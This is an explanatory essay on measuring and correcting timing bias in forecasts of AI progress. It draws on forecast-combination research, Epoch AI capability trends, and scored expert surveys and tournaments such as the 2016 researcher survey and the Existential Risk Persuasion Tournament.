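The analyst can use the best-weight formula to help choose how much to enlarge it. Suppose the analyst thinks the bias may have moved either way, with a typical shift of τ. Since the expected squared error depends on δ only through δ², the analyst can replace δ² with τ². In the example with six old errors and three new ones, a τ of 0.3 gives the old average a weight of 0.22. If the analyst thinks there is only an even chance that this expert's bias moved at all, the analyst should halve τ², which raises the weight to 0.33.

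After six errors of +0.7, widening the prior by a τ of 0.7 moves the estimate 85% of the way towards the seventh error, compared with 14% under a constant-bias model.

Widening the prior isn't quite the same as starting afresh, because the estimated bias stays at +0.66 until a new outcome arrives. Until then, a ten-year forecast still becomes 5.2 years, though with a much wider range. An analyst who believes the old errors are irrelevant must also move the estimate back to zero, which leaves the forecast at ten years.

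### Dating the break in AI

ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 is the obvious candidate for such a change. It brought language models to a much wider public's attention, including that of many experts who had not worked on them, but the jump in capability was smaller. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and it dates GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT, to March 2022. The best score on the index didn't rise again until GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

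Searching for a change in the pace of progress gives a different date. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* analyses the 17 models, out of 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025, that had set a new record on the index. It fits two straight lines that meet at a break, tries 5,000 possible dates for the break, and chooses the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. The 90% interval for the date runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, which excludes the release of ChatGPT. On a separate measure, the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

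A later analysis by Epoch AI, using data up to September 2026, separates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from other models. Reasoning models first appeared in September 2024, and their best score has risen by 14 points a year. The best score among other models rose by 6 points a year. Reasoning models also started about 5 points above the trend for other models, which is equivalent to more than nine months of progress at 6 points a year.

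The date of the change may also depend on whose models an expert follows. A November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's thread, argues that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's and that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. There may have been another change since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. That trend gives about 168 for the date, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174, so this score alone is weak evidence of a new break.

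An expert's bias may change at different times from the pace of AI progress. An expert who continued after April 2024 to extrapolate the old rate of 8.3 points a year would make forecasts about 7 points too low one year ahead and 14 points too low two years ahead. The error would disappear once they adopted the faster trend. Such an expert's bias changes twice, first when progress speeds up and again when the expert adopts the new trend, and the date of the second change differs from one expert to the next.

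The analyst also has to decide whether to divide the record by when forecasts were made or by when they resolve. ChatGPT probably affected errors by changing what experts believed, so it makes sense to divide the record by the date each forecast was made. A change in the pace of progress, however, affects every forecast that resolves after it, including those made before it. An estimate made in early 2023 for the end of 2025 belongs partly to both periods, and putting it wholly in either one will blur the difference between them.

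### Breaks chosen after the fact

The main objection to starting afresh is that people who look for a break can find one where none exists. If the bias never changed over a record of nine errors, an analyst who tries all eight possible break dates will still, roughly a quarter of the time, find one where the average errors before and after differ by more than 1.96 standard errors. The rate for a single test is 5%. The analyst would then discard good data because of a chance difference.

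Epoch AI's estimate is open to the same criticism, since it comes from 17 data points and a search over thousands of dates. The data are 5.7 times as likely under two lines as under one (a Bayes factor of 5.7), which is moderate evidence for a break. In 2,000 resampled data sets, two lines scored better than one about 80% of the time on the stricter of two criteria that penalise extra parameters. Epoch AI also did not compare the break with smooth exponential growth, which could produce a similar pattern without any sudden change.

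Later evidence makes it hard to dismiss the acceleration as noise. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from April 2026, compared how well several curves predicted data not used to fit them. Three of four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and two separate straight lines predicted those three best. The faster trend also continued after the original analysis. Between December 2025 and June 2026, the record on the index rose from 155.1 to 162.5, a rate of 15 points a year.

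This doesn't establish when each expert's bias changed. Analysts can reduce the risk of fitting noise by using outside events to choose the date before they look at the errors. It also helps to use the same date for every expert on a panel unless there is a specific reason not to. Analysts can then check whether allowing for a change at that date improves the correction of later forecasts.

Assuming a typical shift size can also limit the error when that assumption is wrong. In the example with six old errors and three new ones, assuming a typical shift of 0.3 gives an expected squared error of 0.019 if the bias never moved and 0.043 if it moved by 0.7. Dropping the old errors gives 0.030 in both cases. Keeping them at full weight gives 0.010 if the bias never moved and 0.228 if it moved by 0.7.

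## The case for simple averages and very light correction

Estimating a bias, a rate of drift or the date of a break adds noise to the corrected forecast. With only eight outcomes per expert, that noise can cause more error than the bias itself. To limit it, an analyst can give every expert's forecast equal weight and correct the average slightly or not at all.

The main evidence comes from economists' research on how to weight forecasters. Like bias corrections, weights are estimated from track records, so they can fail for the same reasons, even though they don't correct anyone's bias.

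### From optimal weights to the combination puzzle

In 1969, Bates and Granger showed in *The Combination of Forecasts* that combining two sets of airline traffic forecasts could give a lower squared error than either set alone. They based each set's weight on its past errors. If neither forecaster is biased and their errors are independent, with variances v₁ and v₂, the best weight for the first is v₂/(v₁ + v₂), so the more accurate forecaster gets more weight.

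When the errors are correlated, the formula also includes the correlations. A panel of 12 AI experts has 12 error variances and 66 correlations to estimate. With eight outcomes, infinitely many sets of weights would have forecast all eight perfectly, and the record provides no basis for choosing among them.

Economists soon ran into milder versions of this problem. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), a review of more than 200 works, describes a 1974 comparison by Newbold and Granger in which weights based on estimated correlations performed poorly. In a 1982 forecasting competition with 1,001 economic series, a simple average did better than the only other combination method the organisers tried.

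In *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, Stock and Watson (2004) named the pattern the forecast combination puzzle. They forecast economic growth from 1959 to 1999 with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts based on single predictors were unstable over time and between countries, and on average did worse than a simple extrapolation of past growth. Combinations often did better than the extrapolation, and the most successful, such as the plain mean, adjusted least for each forecast's recent performance. Simple averages have stayed competitive since. Wang and colleagues report that a simple average came third on yearly data in a later competition with 100,000 series.

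### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to errors in estimating the weights. Suppose two unbiased experts make independent errors with variances of 0.5 and 0.6. The best weight for the more accurate expert is 0.545, which gives the combined forecast an error variance of 0.273. Equal weights give 0.275, less than 1% more. If an analyst has to estimate the variances from eight errors per expert, the expected squared error rises to about 0.30, roughly 10% worse than with equal weights. The estimated weights would do better only if one expert's error variance were about half the other's or less.

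*The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) shows that estimated weights can also bias the combined forecast, even when all the original forecasts are unbiased.

Another reason is that experts' relative skill changes. Suppose one AI expert habitually expects slow progress and another expects fast progress. After several slow years, the first has the better record and gets most of the weight. If progress then speeds up, the weights favour the wrong expert until enough new outcomes arrive. Stock and Watson found it hard to explain the plain mean's success with a theory that assumes a stable environment.

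But equal weights aren't always safe. Qian and colleagues point out that researchers often screen out poor forecasters before comparing methods, which leaves forecasters of similar quality and so favours equal weights. Researchers may also be less likely to highlight the simple average when it does badly. Adding a poor or redundant forecast can substantially change the average's accuracy. If four of the twelve AI experts work together and always agree, their shared view makes up a third of the average.

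Qian and colleagues also distinguish between matching the best single forecaster and the more ambitious goal of finding the best combination. In a short record of T outcomes, the extra error from estimation falls roughly in proportion to 1/T for the first goal but only about 1/√T for the second. Some of the puzzle may therefore come from seeking the best combination when one forecaster was already about as good as any combination. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* instead attributes the puzzle to the usual statistical tests, which have little power to show that one combination is better than another. More efficient estimation can sometimes avoid this problem.

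### Adding half of the last error

Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, keep the plain average but correct it with its own latest error:

corrected forecast = average forecast + 0.5 × last error of the average.

In this extreme form of forgetting, the analyst applies half of the newest error, ignores all earlier ones, and has nothing to estimate.

They reused Bates and Granger's example, monthly forecasts of the passenger miles that airlines flew in 1953. The better of the two original forecasts had a mean squared error of 188. Averaging the two reduced the error by 20%, to 150, and the correction then reduced it from 150 to 103, or by 31%. The table shows the correction for five of the months.

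| Month | Error of the average | Correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | +21 | −1 | +22 |
| April | +20 | +10.5 | +9.5 |
| May | −3 | +10 | −13 |
| June | −19.5 | −1.5 | −18 |
| July | −7 | −9.75 | +2.75 |

In April the forecast was again much too low, so adding half of March's error helped. In May the error changed sign, so the correction made the forecast worse. The correction reduced the error in nine of the year's twelve months. The errors of neighbouring months had a correlation of about 0.54, and the best factor in hindsight was 0.58, so one half was a lucky choice for these data.

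The benefit depends on how strongly each error resembles the next. If errors average zero and have a correlation of ρ with the previous error, adding a fraction γ of the last one multiplies the squared error by

1 + γ² − 2γρ.

With γ = 0.5 this is 1.25 − ρ, so the correction helps only if ρ is above 0.25. If successive errors are uncorrelated, the correction raises the squared error by 25%. The best choice is γ = ρ, which lowers the squared error by a fraction ρ².

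Liu and Vasnev also simulated a sudden change in this persistence. They generated 120 months of errors for two forecasters, changed the correlations halfway through, and compared the fixed factor of one half with a factor estimated from the whole record so far. The table gives squared errors after the break, relative to those of an uncorrected average, from 5,000 simulations.

| Correlations before and after the break | Fixed, first 12 months | Estimated, first 12 months | Fixed, later months | Estimated, later months |
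|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.6, then 0.2 and 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| 0.2 and 0.1, then 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 and 0.6, then 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The fixed factor did better than the estimated one after every break, because the estimate still relied on old data. But when persistence fell, both corrections made the forecasts worse, and continued to do so after the first year. The breaks changed how long errors lasted but left the forecasters' average error the same, so the simulation doesn't show how well the method works after a jump in bias.

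### Results from professional forecasters

Liu and Vasnev then tested the correction on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter. The table gives the typical error for forecasts one quarter ahead after adding half of the last error, relative to the typical error of the uncorrected average. A value below 1 means the correction reduced the error.

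| Period | Unemployment | Economic growth | Industrial production | Consumer prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 to mid-2025 (prices from 1981) | 1.16 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| The same, without 2020–2022 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 1969–1999 (prices from 1981) | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 2000–2008 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| 2000–2019 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 1.06 |
| 2010–2019 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
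| 2022 to mid-2025 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.70 |

The financial crisis and the pandemic had opposite effects on the unemployment results. The correction reduced the typical error by 17% over 2000–2019, more than in either 2000–2008 or 2010–2019. Those two shorter periods omit only 2009, so the correction must have worked especially well during the crisis. The pandemic produced huge, short-lived errors, which the correction carried into the next forecast. With the pandemic years included, unemployment forecasts were most accurate without correction.

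Estimating the factor from past data helped little. For unemployment, the estimate stayed between 0.40 and 0.54 for most of the period and did about as well as a fixed factor of one half.

### When the last error is old

The one-quarter results assume that the analyst already knows the current quarter's outcome when correcting the forecast for the next one. But the forecasters answer the survey in the middle of a quarter, before the government publishes that quarter's figures. Liu and Vasnev therefore tried replacing the missing outcome with the forecasters' own estimate for the current quarter, and separately tried using the error from a quarter earlier, which is already known. The table shows the typical error after adding half of the past error, for the full period excluding 2020–2022.

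| Forecast and error used | Unemployment | Economic growth | Industrial production | Consumer prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter ahead, latest error | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| One quarter ahead, estimated latest error | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| One quarter ahead, error one quarter older | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.15 |
| Two quarters ahead | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| Three quarters ahead | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.05 |
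| Four quarters ahead | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.07 |

A delay of one quarter turned a gain of about 15% into a loss for three of the four variables. This may help explain why Croushore's corrections and most of Eva and Winkler's failed, since they used only errors known at the time. Four quarters ahead, even the factor that was best in hindsight, 0.1 or 0.2, reduced the typical error by only 1% to 3%. The years since 2022 contain some exceptions, such as a 25% gain for industrial production four quarters ahead, but that period has only fourteen quarters.

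For AI forecasts that take years to resolve, the latest error an analyst can measure is always old. In 2026, the most recent five-year forecast that can be scored dates from 2021, while the forecast that needs correcting is about 2031, five years after the scored outcome. Suppose that errors one year apart have a correlation of 0.8, and that this shrinks by the same proportion with each further year. After five years the correlation is 0.33, and the best correction lowers the squared error by 11%. If the one-year correlation is 0.5, the five-year correlation is only 0.03, so even the best correction gains almost nothing, and correcting the new forecast by half of the old error raises the squared error by 22%.

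This calculation assumes that errors eventually average out to zero. If AI experts have a lasting bias, an old error is as useful as a new one. The US survey suggests that economists' errors are mostly temporary, but it can't show whether the same is true of AI experts.

### Intercept correction

Economists have long made a larger adjustment, called intercept correction, which adds a model's entire last error to its forecast for every future period. *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* (Clements and Hendry, 1996) explains when this works. If the level of a series has just shifted, the last error contains the full shift plus some noise, so adding it removes the bias but also adds that noise to the forecast.

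For a bias b and independent noise of variance v, the expected squared errors one step ahead are:

- no correction: b² + v
- half of the last error: b²/4 + 1.25v
- all of the last error: 2v

With v = 0.5, as in the earlier examples of a single AI expert, adding half of the last error is better than making no correction once the bias exceeds 0.41, which is a 50% error in the ratio of forecast wait to actual wait. Adding the whole error is the best of the three options only when the bias exceeds 1.22, or a ratio of 3.4.

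At longer horizons the noise can grow much more, because the model carries the added error forward from each period to the next. Clements and Hendry tested this on a model of British wages, prices and unemployment. They estimated the model on data up to 1979, the year Margaret Thatcher came to power, and used it to forecast the years up to early 1993. During those years the old relationship between the three no longer seemed to hold. The table combines their reported bias and spread into a typical error for the level of wages, in per cent.

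| Quarters ahead | No correction | Last error added | Average of last four errors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 9.6 | 12.6 | 9.0 |

Adding the last error to the forecast reduced the bias at every horizon, but by eight quarters the extra noise outweighed the reduction in bias. Adding the average of four errors worked better at every horizon, though it adapts more slowly after a break.

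### When all the experts err the same way

Averaging does not reduce an error that every forecaster shares. It works best when some forecasts are too high and others too low, but Wang and colleagues say this rarely happens, because forecasters tend to use similar methods and information.

Suppose twelve AI experts all have a log timing bias of +0.6, and their errors also contain shared noise with a variance of 0.1 and individual noise with a variance of 0.5. A single expert's expected squared error is 0.96. Averaging three experts lowers it to 0.63 and averaging all twelve lowers it to 0.50, but adding more experts can't bring it below 0.46. This fits a 1978 finding, cited by Clemen, that the first two or three forecasters provide most of the improvement from averaging.

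Supporters of light correction can answer that the analyst should correct the panel's average, which requires one correction instead of twelve. The panel's bias is also easier to see than any individual's, because averaging removes most of the individual noise. In Liu and Vasnev's data on six forecasters of US unemployment, adding half of the last error to the average forecast cut its squared error by 49%, while one method that corrected each forecaster separately before averaging raised it by 21%. The 49% reduction again depends on knowing the latest error in time.

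How much the AI panel benefits depends on how the shared bias has changed since the last error. The table gives the expected squared error of the average.

| Shared bias | No correction | Half of the panel's last error added |
|---|---|---|
| Still +0.6 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Was +0.6, now zero | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Was +0.6, now −0.6 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Zero throughout | 0.14 | 0.18 |

This light correction removes almost half of the squared error if the bias has lasted, but nearly doubles it if the bias has disappeared or reversed. With five-year forecasts, the panel's last error is too old to show which case now applies.

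## How AI forecasts made before ChatGPT turned out

AI researchers have a reputation for promising too much too soon. If they deserve it, their bias is negative, and an analyst should move their predicted dates later. The best-known example is a prediction by Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 40 years after his prediction, so Simon's log timing error was −1.39.

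Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), the usual source for a wider pattern. The predictions most often placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were made, and the same was true of the 15 whose dates had already passed.

Those 15 failures are weak evidence of bias. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so only predictions that were too early could have failed by then. The sample is also skewed. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, suspects optimists are more likely to become AI experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a similar collection came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people who answered one interviewer's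 questions in 2011 and 2012. He also thinks later writers exaggerate the early hype. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

Computer scientists surveyed in 1972 were more cautious. Of the 67 British and American respondents, 42% thought human-level AI would take more than 50 years, though 27% expected it within 20, which was clearly too early.

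Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a misread spreadsheet column. Armstrong and Sotala had thought the column showed who was an expert, but it recorded how each person reached a prediction. Both agreed that this was a mistake.

### The 2016 survey of researchers

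Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) provide much better evidence in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In May and June 2016, they contacted researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. The survey covered 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a school history essay and winning the World Series of Poker, and between 24 and 52 people considered each one. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to.

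Levermore (2023) scored the survey's forecasts in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. He used the median answers to questions that asked in how many years a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. By February 2023, 6.5 years had passed. He allowed a year for a laboratory to do the work, so he compared what AI had publicly achieved with what the researchers had expected to be feasible within 5.5 years. They had expected about nine of the 32 milestones, and he judged that AI had reached ten.

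The researchers' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Levermore then tested whether predicting longer or shorter waits would have improved their score, by multiplying every predicted wait by the same factor and rescoring the forecasts. The expected numbers in the table come from linear interpolation between the three stated probabilities.

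| Change to every wait | Milestones expected | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 5 | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times longer | 7 | 0.25 |
| None | 9 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 12 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 15 | 0.29 |

(Levermore's own summary gives 0.26 for the first row.) The unchanged forecasts did best, so a recalibration based on this survey would have left the researchers' dates roughly where they were. The researchers also had some idea of which milestones would come first, since the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore randomly shuffled the forecasts among the milestones.

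The scores are less exact than they look. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest of the three stated probabilities, so a small change in the waits can change the rounded forecasts for several milestones at once. The rulings on which milestones had been met were also partly a matter of opinion. The first version of the post had a Brier score of 0.19. In the comments on *Scoring forecasts*, a reader who was scoring the same survey persuaded Levermore that AI had not yet beaten the best StarCraft players, and that ChatGPT could explain the moves in a computer game. The number of milestones counted as met stayed at ten, but the score worsened to 0.21. The whole increase came from the second ruling, because the explanations had a rounded forecast of 10%, while StarCraft had one of 50%, which scores the same either way.

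The history essay milestone was just as debatable. Levermore judged that AI had not reached it, partly because a teacher had given two of ChatGPT's essays 9 out of 20 or lower. He left out Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, because he did not count it as released by his cut-off. If he had included it, 11 milestones would have counted as met, the Brier score would have been 0.24, and both of the 1.5-times alternatives would have scored 0.29.

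His 90% range for the number met was 7 to 15. In the table, that range corresponds to a log timing bias of −0.2 to +0.4. The survey therefore rules out a large bias in either direction but is consistent with a correction of about 20%.

The wording of the questions mattered about as much as any bias. Other respondents gave the probability that a milestone would be feasible within 10, 20 or 50 years, which should be an equivalent question. For the history essay, the median was 7 years in the version Levermore used and 9.6 years when the two versions were combined. If AI reached the milestone in 2023, the error was zero for the first median and +0.32 for the second.

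### Text ran ahead and robots fell behind

Levermore noticed that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. His table of milestones shows the size of these differences.

| Subject | Milestones | Expected by the researchers | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing text or code, answering questions, explaining moves | 7 | 1.7 | 5 |
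| Playing games, controlling robots | 10 | 4.1 | 1 |
| Everything else, including translation, speech, images, music and mathematics | 15 | 3.4 | 4 |

The overall bias is near zero because two errors in opposite directions cancel out. Errors in the inflation forecasts of the 1970s and 1980s cancelled out similarly, but that bias changed over time, whereas this one differed between subjects at the same time. An analyst who used the overall bias to correct a forecast about coding would have changed it very little, even though the predicted wait should have been much shorter.

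Some of the shortfall in games may not be a forecasting error. The researchers gave a 90% chance that within six years AI would be able to beat the best human players of Angry Birds. It had not done so by 2023, but Levermore thinks the main reason is that no laboratory had seriously tried. The forecasts were scored on what AI had done, although the question was about what was feasible. He guessed that there was a 40% to 50% chance that serious attempts would have added two more milestones from a group of four.

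In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander (2023) rescored the survey that June, judging for himself whether AI had reached each milestone and in what year. He counted the history essay as met, which brought the total to 11, and found six errors in each direction. Only Angry Birds fell outside the researchers' 90% range. Like Levermore, he found little overall bias, though the two rescorings use mostly the same events.

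### The same questions six years later

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and a similar group of researchers. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed. Alexander scored this version too and found that nine milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and none later.

AI had already reached three of the nine milestones before the survey began. A poker program had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, yet the median respondent expected that milestone in 2027. Perhaps respondents assumed that these milestones hadn't been reached and so interpreted them as harder than they were. That doesn't explain the forecasts for the five milestones that judges ruled ChatGPT was the first to reach. The median forecasts for those were 4, 5, 5, 9 and 10 years.

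The five log timing errors average +3.2, but that average is not a sound basis for correcting forecasts. It would turn a ten-year forecast into a five-month one. The log scale magnifies errors when the actual wait is very short, and these five milestones are in the sample because their waits were short.

Alexander explains the contrast with 2016 by saying that many respondents choose a wait that sounds reasonable rather than a date. To them, six years means "hard, but people are working on it", whatever the year. Between the two surveys, the median milestone's forecast date moved three years later, half the time that had passed. If a forecaster always gave the same wait, their bias would grow even though their habit never changed. Suppose someone says "six years" in 2016 and again in 2022, and the milestone arrives in 2023. The first error is ln(6/7), or −0.15, and the second is ln(6/1),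 or +1.79.

This makes it harder to treat bias as a stable trait, since the stable thing here is a way of answering. It also makes it harder to argue that ChatGPT changed everyone's bias, because the poor forecasts came before it. But the two surveys can't show how individuals changed, because only 45 of the 740 people Alexander counts in the second had taken part in the first.

### Benchmarks against everything else

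A tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus shows another split by subject. In 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the 69 with clear outcomes by June 2023. Each forecast was a probability distribution, so Prieto measured how much of it lay below the true value. For an unbiased forecaster, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A run of high shares means outcomes kept exceeding the forecasts.

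He found no evidence of overall bias across the 69 questions. But forecasts of benchmark scores were too low, while forecasts of supercomputer performance and the number of new research papers were too high. Forecasts of economic indicators, such as technology companies' market value, were also slightly too high, though not by a statistically significant amount.

Prieto is cautious about reading this as "capabilities surprise, impact disappoints". The supercomputers mostly run numerical simulations rather than AI, and the number of papers in any six months may depend on conference deadlines. The forecasts also scored rather poorly, with an average log score of 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions of this type (higher is better). Still, the result for benchmarks matches other records. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasts made in 2021 greatly underestimated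 progress on two tests of language models, MATH and MMLU, and forecasts in a follow-up contest for 2023 were too low again.

Analysts recalibrating forecasts should define the reference class before looking at the errors. An analyst using the pooled Metaculus record would leave a new benchmark forecast unchanged, while one using only the benchmark questions would raise it.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

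The largest set of forecasts from just before ChatGPT comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and superforecasters, who had stood out for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. They discussed their forecasts in teams and could win rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two groups disagreed about as much after four months as they had at the start, with the specialists more worried, especially about AI.

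By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* For each group, the table gives the probability that it had assigned to what AI later achieved. The MATH benchmark consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text.

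| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress on all four outcomes, and the superforecasters were further off. If the outcomes were independent, their combined probability would be about 65 times higher under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters'. But improvements in language models drove all four, so that figure overstates the evidence in the experts' favor.

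Experts led on the AI questions, but across all 38 questions in the tournament, superforecasters and experts working in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Climate technology helps explain why the experts' lead disappeared. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. Superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate. They may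 have done better on AI because they knew more about it, or only because people who work on a technology tend to expect more of it.

Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, beat most of the participants. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have slightly outperformed the no-change rule, but it did not outperform the trend rule. These results support simple methods in general more than they support extending trends in AI. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, whereas AI benchmark scores were changing fast.

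The institute also checked whether participants' accuracy on the 38 questions correlated with their estimates of long-run risks to humanity. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

More outcomes will be known in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The 9% figure comes from very few people. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists only five AI specialists who answered that question, and nine who gave a date for advanced AI.

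### Every error has two dates

All these forecasts predate ChatGPT, but most of the errors came to light after it or shortly before.

| Forecasts | Made | Scored up to | Outcomes compared with forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher survey | May–June 2016 | February and June 2023 | Text and code faster, games and robots slower |
| Metaculus tournament | Commissioned in 2019 | June 2023 | Benchmarks higher, computing power and papers lower |
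| Second researcher survey | Summer 2022 | June 2023 | Faster |
| Persuasion tournament | June–October 2022 | Mid-2025 | AI faster, climate technology slower |

An analyst who divides the record by forecast date puts all four rows in the old period. The old period then mixes almost no bias in 2016 with a strong tendency to underestimate progress in 2022. Dividing by outcome date puts the persuasion tournament's AI errors in the new period and splits the 2016 survey, with poker in the old period and most of the question-answering in the new. The bias then seems to jump when ChatGPT appears, even though the errors are the same under both divisions.

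ChatGPT's release made several of the 2016 forecasts look good and several of the 2022 forecasts for the same milestones look terrible. If an analyst records only the date of the outcome, the errors from both surveys go into one average, which describes neither survey accurately.

Keeping both dates makes it possible to separate a forecaster's bias from a change in the world. For a benchmark score, the analyst can write

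error = b + g × a + noise,

where b is the forecaster's bias on the day of the forecast, a is the number of years that the forecast still had to run after the pace of progress changed, and g is the extra progress per year. Take a forecast made in October 2022 for the end of June 2025, on the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index. With Epoch AI's estimated break in April 2024, a is 1.2 years and g is 7.2 points, so the faster pace explains about 9 points of the error. Anything left over is bias or noise.

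The formula can separate b from g only if the forecasts have different mixtures of dates. Four batches of forecasts, made largely by different people about different things, are not enough to estimate both.

### Scoring before the late arrivals

The date of scoring can itself create bias. When Alexander scored the second researcher survey in June 2023, its earliest median forecast was for 2024, so no milestone could yet have been late. He found nine early and none late, and only the nine early ones need explaining.

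Comparing the forecast probabilities with what happened avoids this problem. Alexander reports that eight of the nine milestones had arrived when the respondents gave them less than a 10% chance. Excluding the three that AI had reached before the survey, at least five of the other 29 came that early, but fewer than three should have if the probabilities were accurate. The 2022 respondents underestimated AI progress, though nobody could yet say how large their average timing error would be.

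The Olympiad result has the same weakness as the early milestones. If AI had needed until 2035 to win gold, the question would still be open and would not be among the 38. The benchmark results are better evidence, because a test score on a fixed date can come out below the forecast as easily as above it.

The first survey is old enough to show how much counting only the milestones AI has reached can distort the average error. According to Alexander's dates, AI had reached 11 of the 32 milestones by 2023, and their log timing errors average +0.27. An analyst who used only those errors would cut a ten-year forecast to 7.6 years. But five other milestones were overdue: phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. Their errors are not yet known, but each has an upper limit. Laundry was forecast to take 5.5 years and had taken at least seven,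 so its error was at most ln(5.5/7), or −0.24. Including all five at their upper limits lowers the average to +0.08.

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, has a way to use the remaining milestones too. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with mean b and standard deviation σ. A milestone that has arrived contributes the probability density of its error. One that has not arrived after T years, with a forecast wait of f, contributes the probability that its error is below ln(f/T), which is

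Φ((ln(f/T) − b)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The analyst multiplies the contributions together and looks for the b and σ that make the product largest.

With all 32 milestones and T = 7, the best estimates are b = −0.16 and σ = 0.51. The standard error of b is about 0.12 if the errors are independent, and larger if they aren't. The correction now lengthens the same ten-year forecast to 11.7 years instead of shortening it, but b is so close to zero that there is little reason to correct the forecast at all.

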